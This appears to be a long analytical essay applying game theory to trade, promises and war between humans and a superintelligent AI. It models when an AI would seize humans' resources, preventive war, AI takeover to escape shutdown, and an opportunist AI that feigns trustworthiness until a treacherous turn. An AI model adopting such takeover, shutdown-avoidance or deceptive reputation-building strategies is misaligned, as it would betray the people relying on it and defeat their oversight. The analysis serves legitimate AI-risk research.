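In a collapse of this kind, humans lose only the gains from trade, provided they can manage without the AI. Suppose they have come to depend on it for food and power, so that refusing its help means a loss of 4 instead of 0. With b = 2 and L = 6, they should then rely on it whenever the chance that it will keep its promise is at least 25 percent, compared with 75 percent before. If the loss from refusing is greater than 6, they should rely on it even when they are certain it will cheat.

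### Humans who can neither walk away nor fight

A superintelligence might be able to take everything humans own whether or not they trade with it. In each round, it can take the prize G now, or it can trade once more and take G in the next round. Waiting earns it v + δG, so it waits as long as

v > (1 − δ)G.

The right-hand side is what the AI loses by waiting one more round. Since v only falls, once waiting one more round isn't worth it, waiting longer isn't either.

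With δ = 0.99 and G = 1,000, delaying the prize by one round reduces its value by 10. If v starts at 100 and falls by 5 percent a round, it is about 10.5 in round 45 and 9.9 in round 46. The AI therefore trades for 45 rounds and then takes the prize. Discounted to the start, this plan is worth about 2,210, compared with 1,000 for taking the prize immediately and about 1,680 for trading forever.

Humans may foresee round 46 from the start, but cooperation does not collapse before then. If they stopped trading, the AI would no longer gain anything by waiting and would immediately take what they own. They do better to keep trading and to stay useful for as long as they can.

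The date depends heavily on the figures. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Round in which the AI takes the prize |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| The AI is more patient (δ = 0.999) | 91 |
| The AI is less patient (δ = 0.95) | 15 |
| v falls by 1 percent a round | 231 |
| The prize is twice as large | 33 |
| Taking the prize costs the AI 500 | 60 |
| The AI runs a 1 percent risk of shutdown in every round it waits | 33 |

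A patient AI waits longer because what humans own will still be there to take later, and might even grow. If humans add more than about 1 percent a round to what they own, and the AI couldn't achieve that growth without them, the AI gains by waiting even when v is zero.

Salib gave Filan an everyday version of this reasoning in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because a war would cost something and the trade is expected to continue. The example shows that a much stronger party can prefer trade. However, Guatemala's usefulness isn't running out, while in the AI's case v keeps falling.

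Even if cooperation lasts a long time, its terms may be bad for humans. The AI could break many of its smaller promises, since humans couldn't punish it by leaving. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed. For humans, that could be less than they had before AI existed. In Mohseni's example, the AI gradually becomes stronger and more independent. Humans fall below their pre-AI standard while the AI still needs them, because its bargaining power grows before that need ends. Near the end, they receive only enough to sustain their labor and institutions, and they lose even that when the AI stops needing them.

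### Humans who can still strike first

Before an AI becomes that strong, there will probably be a period in which humans could still shut it down. If they foresee in round 10 that it could take the prize in round 46, they have a reason to shut it down while they can. The AI would rather avoid a fight, so it might promise never to take the prize, but nothing would hold it to that promise in round 46.

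Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but at least one of them can't bind itself to keep it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this idea to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. Such a war can happen even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or motives. The declining state may attack just because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to keep Austria and Germany from attacking. But it would have had good reason to push harder once it had grown stronger, so the promise would have been worthless.

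Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how fast power has to shift before war becomes unavoidable. Let M₁(t) be what the AI could secure by fighting in round t, M₂(t) what humans could secure, and B the value of everything the two sides have to share from then on. The AI can't credibly promise to accept less in the next round than it could secure by fighting then. War follows if

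δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much the AI's fighting position improves in one round. The right side measures how much a war would destroy that the AI and humans could otherwise share.

Suppose everything is worth 100, a war would destroy 20 percent of it, and both sides are so patient that a single round's income hardly matters. The AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today, so humans can expect 56 from fighting now (70 percent of the remaining 80). If the AI's chance will rise to 60 percent next round, it will then be able to expect 48 from fighting. That leaves at most 52 for humans, which is less than 56, so they attack now. If its chance will rise only to 50 percent, it will be able to expect 40, which leaves up to 60 for humans and makes a peaceful bargain possible. With these figures, war becomes unavoidable when the AI's chance of winning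 rises by more than 25 percentage points in one round.

Slower growth makes peace possible but doesn't ensure it. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes all the demands, and once it is stronger, it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. As a result, much smaller shifts in power can lead to war. If δ is 0.99 and humans would lose 20 rounds' worth of everything in dispute by fighting, they would attack to stop the AI's chance of winning from rising from 30 to 31 percent. Humans are therefore more likely to keep the peace if they can count on a share of its benefits.

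The danger is greater if striking first improves a side's odds, because a side that bargains gives the other a chance to strike first. When war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake and both sides are very patient, Powell's condition makes war certain if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Filan suggested to Salib that humans might attack before the AI became too strong, and that the AI, expecting this, would attack even earlier. Salib accepted that a predictable war, or a predictable end to trade in the near future, would probably bring the conflict forward to today. He thought an end two million years away might be too remote to matter.

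Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to show why repetition may not sustain cooperation. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can plan to cooperate until the other betrays him and then retaliate, because by then he would be dead. Humans face the same problem with a superintelligence. They can respond to a small breach by refusing the next deal, but after a takeover they may have no next deal to refuse.

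Trade itself can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it couldn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. Humans selling chips to an AI might have the same worry. Powell finds that a series of small concessions needn't end in war if each one shifts power only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that shifts it suddenly, such as control of a mountain pass. Selling chips in small batches might therefore be safe, unless the AI suddenly becomes much more dangerous at some quantity.

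Humans' ability to shut the AI down gives it a motive to take over. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns an amount r every round until humans shut it down, with a 1 percent chance of shutdown each round. It can end that risk by taking over, at a one-time cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, remaining under human control is worth about 50r, while taking over is worth 99r minus the cost. The AI therefore takes over unless the cost is more than about 49 rounds' income.

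Saklakov also argues that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, because rational humans would foresee the attempt and try to shut the AI down first. The AI in this model earns as much without humans as with them, so the result applies most directly once v has reached zero. While v is positive, the AI would also lose the trade by taking over. Reducing the risk of shutdown would give the AI less reason to attack, but humans might also give up their best chance to stop it later.

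Fearon suggests that a rising side can sometimes avoid a preventive war by limiting its own strength. Salib and Goldstein similarly propose that the law could forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and that AIs would have to comply to keep their rights. Salib told Filan that an AI might agree to slower progress, giving up a chance of an even better outcome in return for less risk. This could work if humans could verify compliance and stop violations early, but without those safeguards an AI's promise to limit its strength would be no more credible than a promise not to use it.

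A motive for war doesn't make war certain. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the First World War, though he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war. Goldstein (2025) applied the same theory to a possible war between humans and AI and argued that commitment problems are unusually likely in that case.

### 1,667 trades or one war

In a more hopeful argument, Goldstein and Salib use a simple model to argue that trade can be worth more than war. In each round, each side chooses whether to attack or trade. If both trade, each earns 3. If only one attacks, it earns 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Any attack ends the game. Since 1,667 rounds of trade earn each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 from an attack, they conclude that both do best to keep trading.

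They ignore discounting, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the players are extremely patient. At δ = 0.9995, it takes 3,583 trades to outweigh an attack. At δ = 0.99, no number is enough, because even trading forever is worth only 300. Trade can outweigh an attack only if δ is above 0.9994, which follows from the stopping rule with v = 3 and G = 5,000.

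War also remains an equilibrium, no matter how long trade could last. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. If it thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or trade, it should trade only if peace would bring it more than 6,000, which would take more than 2,000 trades.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but the people studied had no reason to think their trading partners would soon have nothing to offer.

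Salib and Goldstein seem to contradict themselves about the number of rounds. In a footnote, they rule out a predetermined number, but in their appendix they derive cooperation by backward induction in a game of exactly three rounds.

### The three-round game with earnings lost and kept

The appendix uses smaller payoffs. If both sides honor their contract, each earns 4 per round, or 12 over three rounds of trade. If only one side attacks in a round, it gets 10 and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2.

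Three rounds are enough because an attacker forfeits its earlier earnings and finishes the game with 10 in total. An AI that has earned 8 from two rounds of trade would therefore finish with 10 if it attacked in round 3, and with 12 if it traded again. Trade is the better choice in the last round, so cooperation does not unravel backward from there.

Now suppose the players keep what they have earned. This calculation uses the payoffs from Salib and Goldstein's article and changes only that rule, but it does not appear in the article. The table shows what a player ends up with after two rounds of trade, depending on what happens in round 3.

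| Round 3 | Total if an attack wipes out earlier earnings | Total if players keep earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Both trade | 12 | 12 |
| This player attacks, the other trades | 10 | 18 |
| Both attack | 2 | 10 |
| This player trades, the other attacks | 0 | 8 |

If each side keeps its earlier earnings, attacking is better in round 3 whatever the other side does. An attacker ends with a total of 18 rather than 12 if the other side trades, and 10 rather than 8 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack, and each adds 2 to its total.

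In round 2, a player who trades with a willing partner earns 4 now and 2 in round 3, for a total of 6. Attacking that partner would earn 10 at once. If the other side attacks, attacking back earns 2 and trading earns nothing. Both therefore attack in round 2. The same reasoning applies in round 1, so both attack at the start and finish with 2 each. Adding more rounds wouldn't change this, as long as both sides know which one is last.

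This early collapse happens because both sides can attack. If the AI alone could attack, it would trade in rounds 1 and 2, attack in round 3 and finish with 18. Humans could do no better than to trade with it until then, as in the example that ended in round 46.

So the footnote is right about the game in which the players keep their earnings, and the appendix is right about the one in which they lose them. Even in the appendix's game, broken contracts can lead to war. If both sides break their contracts in round 1, they earn only 1 each, and two more rounds of trade could raise each side's total to at most 9. Attacking for 10 then looks better, so they go to war.

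Salib and Goldstein expect the players to cooperate because they consider cooperation the only risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safer bet for a player who can't tell what the other will do. But a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or cooperate has an expected payoff of 6 from either choice, so neither is safer by that test.

### When an attacker would lose its earnings

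Forfeiture is realistic when a war would destroy the attacker's accumulated wealth. An AI could lose most of its savings if it held them as bank deposits, shares in human companies or data centers within reach of human weapons. An AI that spent its earnings as it went would have little to lose, as with the prime-hunting AI, which would still have all the primes it had found.

Even a partial loss can deter an attack. In the three-round game, attacking in round 3 brings the AI 6 more than trading, so trading is better if an attack would destroy more than three quarters of the 8 it has already earned. In a game of 100 rounds, the AI would have earned 396 by the last round, and losing just over 1.5 percent of that would be enough to deter it. A long history of trade could therefore protect humans even with a known last round, but only if the AI kept its savings where a war would reach them. An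 AI planning an attack would have time to move them.

Humans could also deter an attack with a "dead hand" system. Salib and Goldstein suggest one that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips after an attack. Since most ordinary computing uses other hardware, they expect this to hurt the AI far more than it would hurt humans. The system would be a stronger deterrent if it could also destroy chips the AI already has. Otherwise, an AI might attack once it had enough chips.

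### How powerful would the AI have to be?

Salib and Goldstein respond to worries about a much stronger AI by arguing that only an extremely powerful one could attack without losing anything. Its weapons would have to be cheap to make, deadly to humans but harmless to everything else, and too fast for humans to destroy anything in response. Any weaker AI would lose something by fighting, and it might still gain from human labor through comparative advantage.

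This is a good reply for an AI that is only moderately stronger than humans. It is much weaker for a superintelligence, which might well have such weapons. An attack can also be worthwhile even if the AI suffers losses. In the stopping rule, losses of C reduce the prize from G to G − C. With the original figures, losses equal to half the prize would delay the attack from round 46 to round 60, and losses equal to 90 percent of it would delay the attack to round 91. If v keeps falling toward zero, the AI will eventually attack unless its losses would at least equal the prize.

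Mohseni finds a related limit on what humans could keep by threatening damage. Suppose the AI doesn't need humans or care about them. A bargain can then leave humans better off than before AI only if the fraction of the AI's potential output they can destroy is larger than the fraction of resources they need to match their old standard of living. If AI has made resources ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of the resources to live as well as before, so they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output. As that output grows, a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of it.

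Salib and Goldstein argue that giving rights to a moderately powerful AI would at worst delay a war that would otherwise start immediately. But they acknowledge that the delay could hurt humans. The AI might use its earnings to become so much stronger that humans, who would have had some chance of winning the early war, would have none in the later one.

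## Can doubt about the AI's motives keep it cooperating?

The unraveling argument assumes humans know that the AI will break its promise as soon as it benefits from doing so. Suppose they instead see a 1 percent chance that its training left it with a real attachment to keeping its word. Two papers from the early 1980s showed that even a doubt this small can keep competitors out of nearly every town in Selten's chain-store game.

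### The shop that might enjoy a price war

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's story, but in their version only the store knows whether it is "strong" or "weak". A strong store prefers a price war to sharing a town, perhaps because it has unusually low costs or just likes being tough. A weak store loses money in a price war, as it does in Selten's. The competitors think there is a small chance that the store is strong.

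In their worked example, a competitor gains by entering if the chance of a price war is below 50 percent, and competitors initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the store is strong. Suppose the store is weak and has 20 towns. If someone enters the first town, the store could save money there by accommodating, but a strong store would never do that, so all the later competitors would learn that this one is weak. Selten's induction would then apply to the other 19 towns. The store would be giving up 19 towns to avoid one price war, so it fights. The first competitor can work this out and stays away, and so do most of the others. A weak store might give in only once four towns remain, and the first competitor to enter is the one with three towns left.

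If the chance of a strong store is one in a thousand, competitors still stay out while more than ten towns remain.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts 1981) reached the same conclusion from a different doubt. Its competitors suspect that the store may be following a fixed rule of fighting everyone, whatever it costs. Milgrom and Roberts asked how many entries a store that always fights would face. Some competitors have poor alternatives and are more willing to risk a price war, but suppose every competitor stays out if it sees at least a 25 percent chance of war. Then at most 4 ever enter if they initially gave the fixed rule a chance of one in a thousand, 9 if they gave it one in a million, and 14 if they gave it one in a billion, no matter how many towns there are. Anyone who enters must have thought a war less than 25 percent likely, so each war makes the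 fixed rule at least four times as probable as before, and entry stops once that probability reaches 25 percent.

Competitors may not need to doubt the store's motives. Milgrom and Roberts describe a store that faces two competitors in turn and loses 0.2 by fighting the first. Both competitors know this, but the store isn't sure that the second one does. It sees an even chance that fighting the first would keep the second out, which would be worth 1. The store would therefore fight, for an average gain of 0.3, and the first competitor stays out despite knowing that the fight itself would be a loss for the store. An AI might similarly keep a promise to someone who knows its motives in order to influence someone else who may not.

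### Beliefs and strategies that fit together

Game theorists call a player's motives its type when the other players are unsure of them. Suppose the AI is one of two types, a keeper that always keeps its promises or an opportunist that keeps them only while doing so benefits it. Humans assign a probability p to the AI being a keeper.

Bayes' rule tells them how to revise p. If an opportunist would have kept this particular promise with probability x, then after a kept promise

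new p = p / [p + (1 − p)x].

The bottom of the fraction is the total chance of a kept promise, counting both types. If p starts at 1 percent, a kept promise raises it to about 2 percent when an opportunist would have kept the promise half the time, and to 100 percent when an opportunist would certainly have broken it. If an opportunist would certainly have kept the promise, p stays at 1 percent, because both types would have done the same thing. A broken promise always reduces p to zero.

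Humans need to know the opportunist's strategy to revise p, but its strategy depends on how they will revise p. Kreps and Wilson's solution to this circularity is the sequential equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for every point in the game. The strategies must be best from every point onward, given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule doesn't apply after an event that has zero probability under the strategies, because it would require dividing by zero.

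Beliefs after such "impossible" events can strongly affect what players do. Kreps and Wilson found an equilibrium in which even a strong store avoids a price war with the first of two competitors, because the second would take one as a sign of weakness. They set this equilibrium aside as implausible. The promise game avoids the problem because a keeper, by definition, never breaks a promise, so any breach proves that the AI is an opportunist.

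### Solving the promise game from its last round

Let b and L both be 1, so the trust threshold, q = L/(b + L), is 1/2. Humans should then rely on a promise if they think the AI has at least a 50 percent chance of keeping it. Let v = 4 and g = 2 as before, with no discounting for now. Assume also that humans consider only the current round's expected gains and losses when they decide.

With one round left, an opportunist breaks its promise, so humans rely on the AI only if p is at least q.

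With two rounds left, an opportunist that cheats gets 6 now and nothing later, because humans then know its type. If it keeps its promise, it gets 4 now and can get 6 in the last round if humans still rely on it. They will if p is already 50 percent or more, so in that case the opportunist is certain to keep its promise.

Suppose that p is 30 percent. If humans were certain that an opportunist would keep its promise, a kept promise would leave p at 30 percent. They would stay away in the last round, so the opportunist would do better to cheat now. If they were certain that it would cheat, a kept promise would convince them that it was a keeper, so it would do better to keep its promise. The only solution is for the opportunist to randomize, keeping its promise at the rate that makes a kept promise raise p to exactly 50 percent, which is about 43 percent of the time. Across both types, the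 chance of a kept promise is then 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. That is above the trust threshold, so humans rely on the AI now, even though they wouldn't trust it in the last round if p were still 30 percent.

For any p below q, the total chance of a kept promise with two rounds left is p/q. Humans need this to be at least q, so they rely on the AI if p is at least q². With three rounds left, a kept promise has to raise p to q², so its total chance is p/q² and the threshold is q³. Each extra round multiplies the threshold by q again. With n rounds left, counting the current one, humans rely on the AI if

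p ≥ qⁿ.

The opportunist always keeps its promise while p meets the next round's threshold, qⁿ⁻¹. After that it randomizes between keeping its promise and cheating, until the last round, when it always cheats.

Humans must randomize too when p is exactly at the threshold, because relying on the AI then brings them nothing on average. The opportunist will randomize only if cheating now, which earns 6, is worth the same as cooperating now, which earns 4 plus some chance of 6 in the next round. For the two to be equal, humans must rely on the AI in the next round with probability 1/3, or g/(v + g) in general.

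Suppose the game has 100 rounds and p is 1 percent. Then p is above 0.5 to the seventh power (0.0078) but below 0.5 to the sixth (0.0156), so humans are certain to rely on the AI with seven rounds left but not with six. The table shows the case where the AI has kept every promise and humans have trusted it in every round so far.

| Rounds left | p | Chance that humans rely on the AI | Chance that an opportunist keeps its promise |
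|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 1% | 100% | 64% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 33% | 49% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% | 48% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 33% | 47% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 0% |

In a 100-round game, an opportunist keeps its promise in each of the first 93 rounds and might cheat only in the last seven. This danger zone would still be seven rounds long in a game of 10,000 rounds. On average, humans gain about 93.3 over the 100 rounds and the AI earns 378, compared with 6 if it had cheated at the start.

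These results agree with Kreps and Wilson's paper. With n towns left, a competitor stays out if the chance that the store is strong is above bⁿ. Their b is the chance of war at which a competitor breaks even, so it corresponds to q. Their formula for how often a weak store fights gives the same percentages as the last column. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, mentions an unpublished model by Wilson in which a 0.8 percent chance of an unusual type keeps a store fighting until seven periods from the end, which is what a threshold of one half would give. Camerer and Weigelt, in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, turned the promise version into an eight-round laboratory lending game with a borrower who may or may not prefer to repay.

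A promise is more fragile than a threat, though. The store can prove itself by fighting whenever a competitor enters, but the AI can prove itself only if humans rely on it. If they stay away even once in the danger zone, they learn nothing, so p stays the same while the threshold keeps rising, and they never come back. For the same reason, a store with a poor reputation can improve it by fighting, but an AI whose p is too low at the start never gets the chance to keep a promise.

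AI safety researchers have a name for conduct like the opportunist's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with hostile goals behaves well until humans can no longer easily intervene. In the promise game, humans know that this may be coming and roughly when, and they still gain by trusting the AI in the early rounds. They don't come to trust its motives, however. After 93 kept promises p is still 1 percent, because an opportunist would have kept all of them too. (Whether humans could learn more from a real AI's conduct is another matter.)

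### When one betrayal costs a thousand times what a kept promise brings

The seven-round danger zone depends on humans losing no more from a broken promise than they gain from a kept one. Suppose instead that they lose 999 from a broken promise (L) and gain 1 from a kept one (b). The trust threshold is then 99.9 percent, and each extra round lowers the required p by only 0.1 percent of its value. With p at 1 percent, humans will not rely on the AI at all unless at least 4,603 rounds remain, which is about 384 years if a round is a month.

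The table gives the length of the danger zone for different losses and different starting values of p, with b = 1 throughout.

| L | q | p = 50% | p = 1% | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 7 | 20 |
| 9 | 90% | 7 | 44 | 132 |
| 99 | 99% | 69 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 693 | 4,603 | 13,809 |

When L is large, the danger zone lasts roughly (L/b) × ln(1/p) rounds. Making the loss ten times as large makes the danger zone about ten times as long, while making p ten thousand times smaller, from 1 percent to one in a million, only triples it. The length of the danger zone is therefore much more sensitive to how much humans stand to lose than to how little they trust the AI's motives.

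In a game of only 100 rounds, humans need p to be at least 0.999 to the hundredth power, or about 90.5 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for a single round. The longer game therefore lowers the trust they need by less than ten percentage points. With b = L = 1, it lowers the requirement from 50 percent to almost nothing.

This matters for a superintelligence because the losses people worry about most are permanent. If relying on it means giving it control of the power grid or the army, L might be thousands of times b. Humans who already trust its motives could still rely on it, but for those who don't, only an extremely long relationship could justify the risk.

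When the stakes are high, the main harm in this equilibrium is often lost trade rather than betrayal. With v = 4 and g = 2, humans rely on the AI only a third of the time once they reach the threshold, and the first refusal ends the relationship, so they tend to leave within a few rounds of entering the danger zone. The chance that an opportunist has betrayed them by then is under 0.2 percent.

But if the AI's temptation is also large (g = 1,000), it will wait only if humans are very likely to trust it in the next round, so in this equilibrium they do so 99.6 percent of the time. Trade then lasts much longer, and the chance of a betrayal at some point rises to about 20 percent. Humans trust the AI more often here because it has more to gain by cheating them. With randomized strategies, each side's rate depends on what keeps the other side indifferent. But humans at the threshold have no reason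 of their own to choose 99.6 percent over any other figure, so I put less weight on this part of the model than on the thresholds.

### Stakes that change from round to round

Real dealings with an AI wouldn't have the same stakes every time. If each round has its own b and L, it also has its own q, and the threshold becomes the product of the q values for the current round and all later ones. With four rounds left and q values of 50, 90, 99 and 99.9 percent, p must be at least 44.5 percent for humans to begin.

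A single catastrophic round at the end adds little to the danger zone. If p is 1 percent and q is 50 percent in every round except the last, where it is 99.9 percent, the danger zone grows from seven rounds to eight. It grows so little because humans can refuse to rely on the AI in the last round, and they nearly always do. If the AI could gain 1,000 by cheating in that round, humans would rely on it only 0.2 percent of the time. The very large danger zones in the table above require many dangerous rounds.

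The order of the stakes doesn't affect the product, but it does affect the opportunist. In the danger zone, it keeps its promise only if the extra gain from cheating now is no more than everything it could get by cheating in the next round:

g now ≤ v + g in the next round.

With v = 4 and g = 2 in later rounds, an opportunist will pass up a gain of 6 now but not one of 7. Earlier in the game, it might pass up a larger gain because it can count on more than one further round of trust. But it would need about 250 more rounds at these stakes to pass up a gain of 1,000. If it won't pass up the gain in a round, that round is effectively the last. An opportunist is certain to cheat in that round, so humans should rely on the AI only if p is at least the round's q.

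The AI therefore has more reason to stay honest for now if the gain from cheating is growing, and may cheat early if it is shrinking. Suppose v is 1, cheating brings an extra 10 this year, and humans announce that new checks will reduce this to 5 next year. Near the end of the game, the AI compares 10 for cheating now with 6 for waiting a year, and cheats now. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied this kind of choice, in which someone whose motives are uncertain builds trust through reliable service and must decide when to exploit that trust. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies a similar trade-off to AI agents hired for tasks, which can bluff about a hard task to earn a fee now or protect the reputation that keeps them employed.

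The AI also waits only if it doesn't discount the future too heavily. It values next round's opportunity at δ(v + g), which must be at least g. With v = 4 and g = 2, any δ above one third meets this condition.

If v is falling, the condition gets harder to meet, but doubt about the AI's motives can still help a good deal. In the earlier example, where v started at 4 and fell by 10 percent a round (with g = 2 and δ = 0.99), trade with a known opportunist was impossible from round 28 on. With doubt, an opportunist can keep its promise now and still hope to cheat in the next round. Discounting reduces the value of g by only about 0.02 for each round it waits, so it is willing to wait until v falls below 0.02, which happens after round 51. Round 51 becomes the effective last round. With b = 2, L = 6 and p at 1 percent, the danger zone is 17 rounds long, so an opportunist keeps every promise through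 round 34.

That result depends on g being small. If the AI could gain 1,000 by cheating in any round in which humans trust it, it would cheat in round 1. This follows from the stopping rule in the previous section, with v + g as the prize. Doubt about the AI's motives gives humans a reason to keep trusting it but doesn't make the AI more patient.

Doubt helps even less if the AI can seize everything without being trusted. An opportunist values its reputation because humans would withdraw if it lost it. If it can seize everything whether or not they withdraw, its reputation protects only the trade it would be giving up anyway. A high p might still persuade humans not to strike first, so an opportunist could have a reason to look like a keeper while it is weak, but that reason would disappear once humans could no longer hurt it.

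### Humans who look more than one round ahead

The derivation assumed that humans consider only the current round. This fits a series of people who each deal with the AI once, like the competitors in the 20 towns. A government or a long-lived company would also care about later rounds.

This doesn't matter in the basic game. Kreps and Wilson say that their solution is the same whether the store faces 20 competitors or one competitor 20 times. The same is true of the promise game as set out above. In the danger zone, a kept promise moves p exactly to the next threshold, where humans gain nothing on average, so looking ahead gives them no extra reason to take a chance now.

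Looking ahead does matter if the opportunist is too impatient to wait. It would cheat at the first opportunity, so one kept promise would prove that the AI is a keeper and that every later round is safe. With b = L = 1, humans who consider only the current round would need p to be at least 50 percent to trust the AI in the first round. Humans who count all 100 rounds would need only 1 in 101, because a 1 percent chance of gaining 100 is worth slightly more than a 99 percent chance of losing 1. With L = 999, they would need about 91 percent, so even far-sighted humans would have to be fairly confident in the AI already before the first round was worth the risk.

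A person who takes such a risk also benefits everyone else, because they learn whether the AI is the kind that keeps its bargains. If each person bears their own losses, they might all wait for someone else to go first. Humans would then act as if they were short-sighted, even if each cares about the future.

Long-lived humans could also build a reputation of their own. Kreps and Wilson study a store and a single competitor, each unsure about the other's payoffs. The competitor might gain by entering even if it has to fight. The result resembles a game of chicken, in which each side accepts losses in the hope that the other will give in first. By analogy, humans might refuse a profitable deal to convince the AI that they punish every small breach. If both sides were trying to build reputations, they would lose some of the gains from trade in the process.

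### When both sides can cheat

Humans in the promise game can only trust or stay away, but in many real bargains they could cheat too. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) study that case in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Two players, Row and Column, each cooperate or defect in every round. Column thinks there is a small chance that Row can play only tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move.

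If Row defects right after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is an ordinary player, and both defect from then on. Row therefore has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. Column has a reason to cooperate because the possible gain is so large. Rasmusen gives an example with 10,001 rounds and a 1 percent chance that Row cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. Each player gets 5 in a round where both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other loses 5. Even if an ordinary Row would defect in every round, Column can expect about 495 from cooperating until Row defects, and only 0.1 from always defecting. Since Column will cooperate, an ordinary Row does better to cooperate too until near the end.

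Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 1.5 and the victim gets −1. If there is a 10 percent chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, an ordinary Row is certain to imitate one while more than 72 rounds remain. If the chance is 1 percent, this is certain only while more than 702 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues describe their bounds as loose, so the final stretch in which defection is a risk may be much shorter.

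Even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, Column may benefit from acting as if it didn't, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows.

The kind of doubt matters more here than in the promise game. Suppose Column thinks Row might simply enjoy cooperating, and everyone knows that Column is an ordinary player. Kreps and colleagues find that both then defect throughout, apart from any type that would cooperate regardless. Column will defect in the last round whatever Row does, and if Row's kindness doesn't depend on Column's conduct, Column has no reason to hold back earlier either. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation because it punishes defection. So in a bargain that humans could also break, a chance that the AI is unconditionally honest wouldn't keep them honest. They would have to think it might break its side if they broke theirs.

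### Almost any outcome, with the right kind of oddity

The keeper is only one of many unusual types that humans might imagine, and the outcome can depend heavily on which type they choose. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show this in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. In a two-player game that lasts long enough, a tiny chance that the players are "crazy" in a suitable way can support almost any average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself.

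The simplest version of their proof starts with a plan that both players prefer to the usual one-round outcome. A crazy player follows the plan until someone departs from it, then switches to the one-round outcome for good. Sane players therefore also follow the plan until near the end, because departing earlier would forfeit all the later benefits. The plan can be generous to both players or heavily favor one.

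The promise game shows how lopsided the bargain can be. Suppose the only change is that the unlikely AI humans have in mind is an extortionist instead of a keeper. The extortionist keeps its word only if humans pay it 0.9 in advance each round, and it cheats forever after a missed payment. With b = L = 1, humans now gain 0.1 from a kept promise and lose 1.9 from a broken one. An opportunist does best to imitate the extortionist, because accepting less would reveal it as an opportunist. The trust threshold rises to 95 percent, and if the extortionist has a 1 percent chance of existing, the danger zone lasts 90 rounds instead of seven. In a long game humans still trade with the AI most of the time, but they gain a tenth as much from each kept promise as before.

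Kreps and Wilson had suspected something like this in 1982, when they wrote that the analysis may come down to how one picks the initial doubt, and that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." But Fudenberg and Maskin think the approach is still useful to someone willing to judge which kinds of irrationality are likely. That person can argue against an equilibrium by showing that it requires an implausible kind.

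This makes an AI's training relevant. Developers try to make AIs honest, and nobody deliberately trains one to extort a payment of 0.9 a round, so a keeper seems the more natural type to imagine. But training might also produce an AI that is honest only under the conditions it has met so far, such as humans being useful. Suppose the only alternative to an opportunist is an AI that keeps every promise until 20 rounds remain and then cheats. Humans would refuse to deal with either type in the last 20 rounds, so the backward induction would start 20 rounds earlier. In the game with 100 rounds, b = L = 1 and p at 1 percent, an opportunist would be certain to keep its promises only in the first 73 rounds, instead of the first 93.

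Milgrom and Roberts considered types like this for the chain store, including ones that fight until a fixed number of towns remain and then stop. They found that adding these types wouldn't change the pattern of the equilibrium, as long as competitors still think the store might fight to the very end. The corresponding requirement for the AI is demanding, because humans must think it possible that the AI would keep its word even in the last round, when they have nothing left to offer it.

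## Can humans learn the AI's motives from the promises it keeps?

For most of the 100-round promise game, humans learn nothing about the AI's motives from the promises it keeps, because an opportunist keeps them as reliably as a keeper does.

Only the last few promises give humans evidence about the AI's motives. When p is 1 percent, the odds that the AI is a keeper are 1 to 99. Each kept promise multiplies those odds by 1/x, where x is the chance that an opportunist would have kept it too. In the first 93 rounds x is 100 percent, so the odds don't change. Over the next six rounds x falls from 64 to 33 percent. If the AI keeps all six promises, the odds become even, because an opportunist would do so only once in 99 tries.

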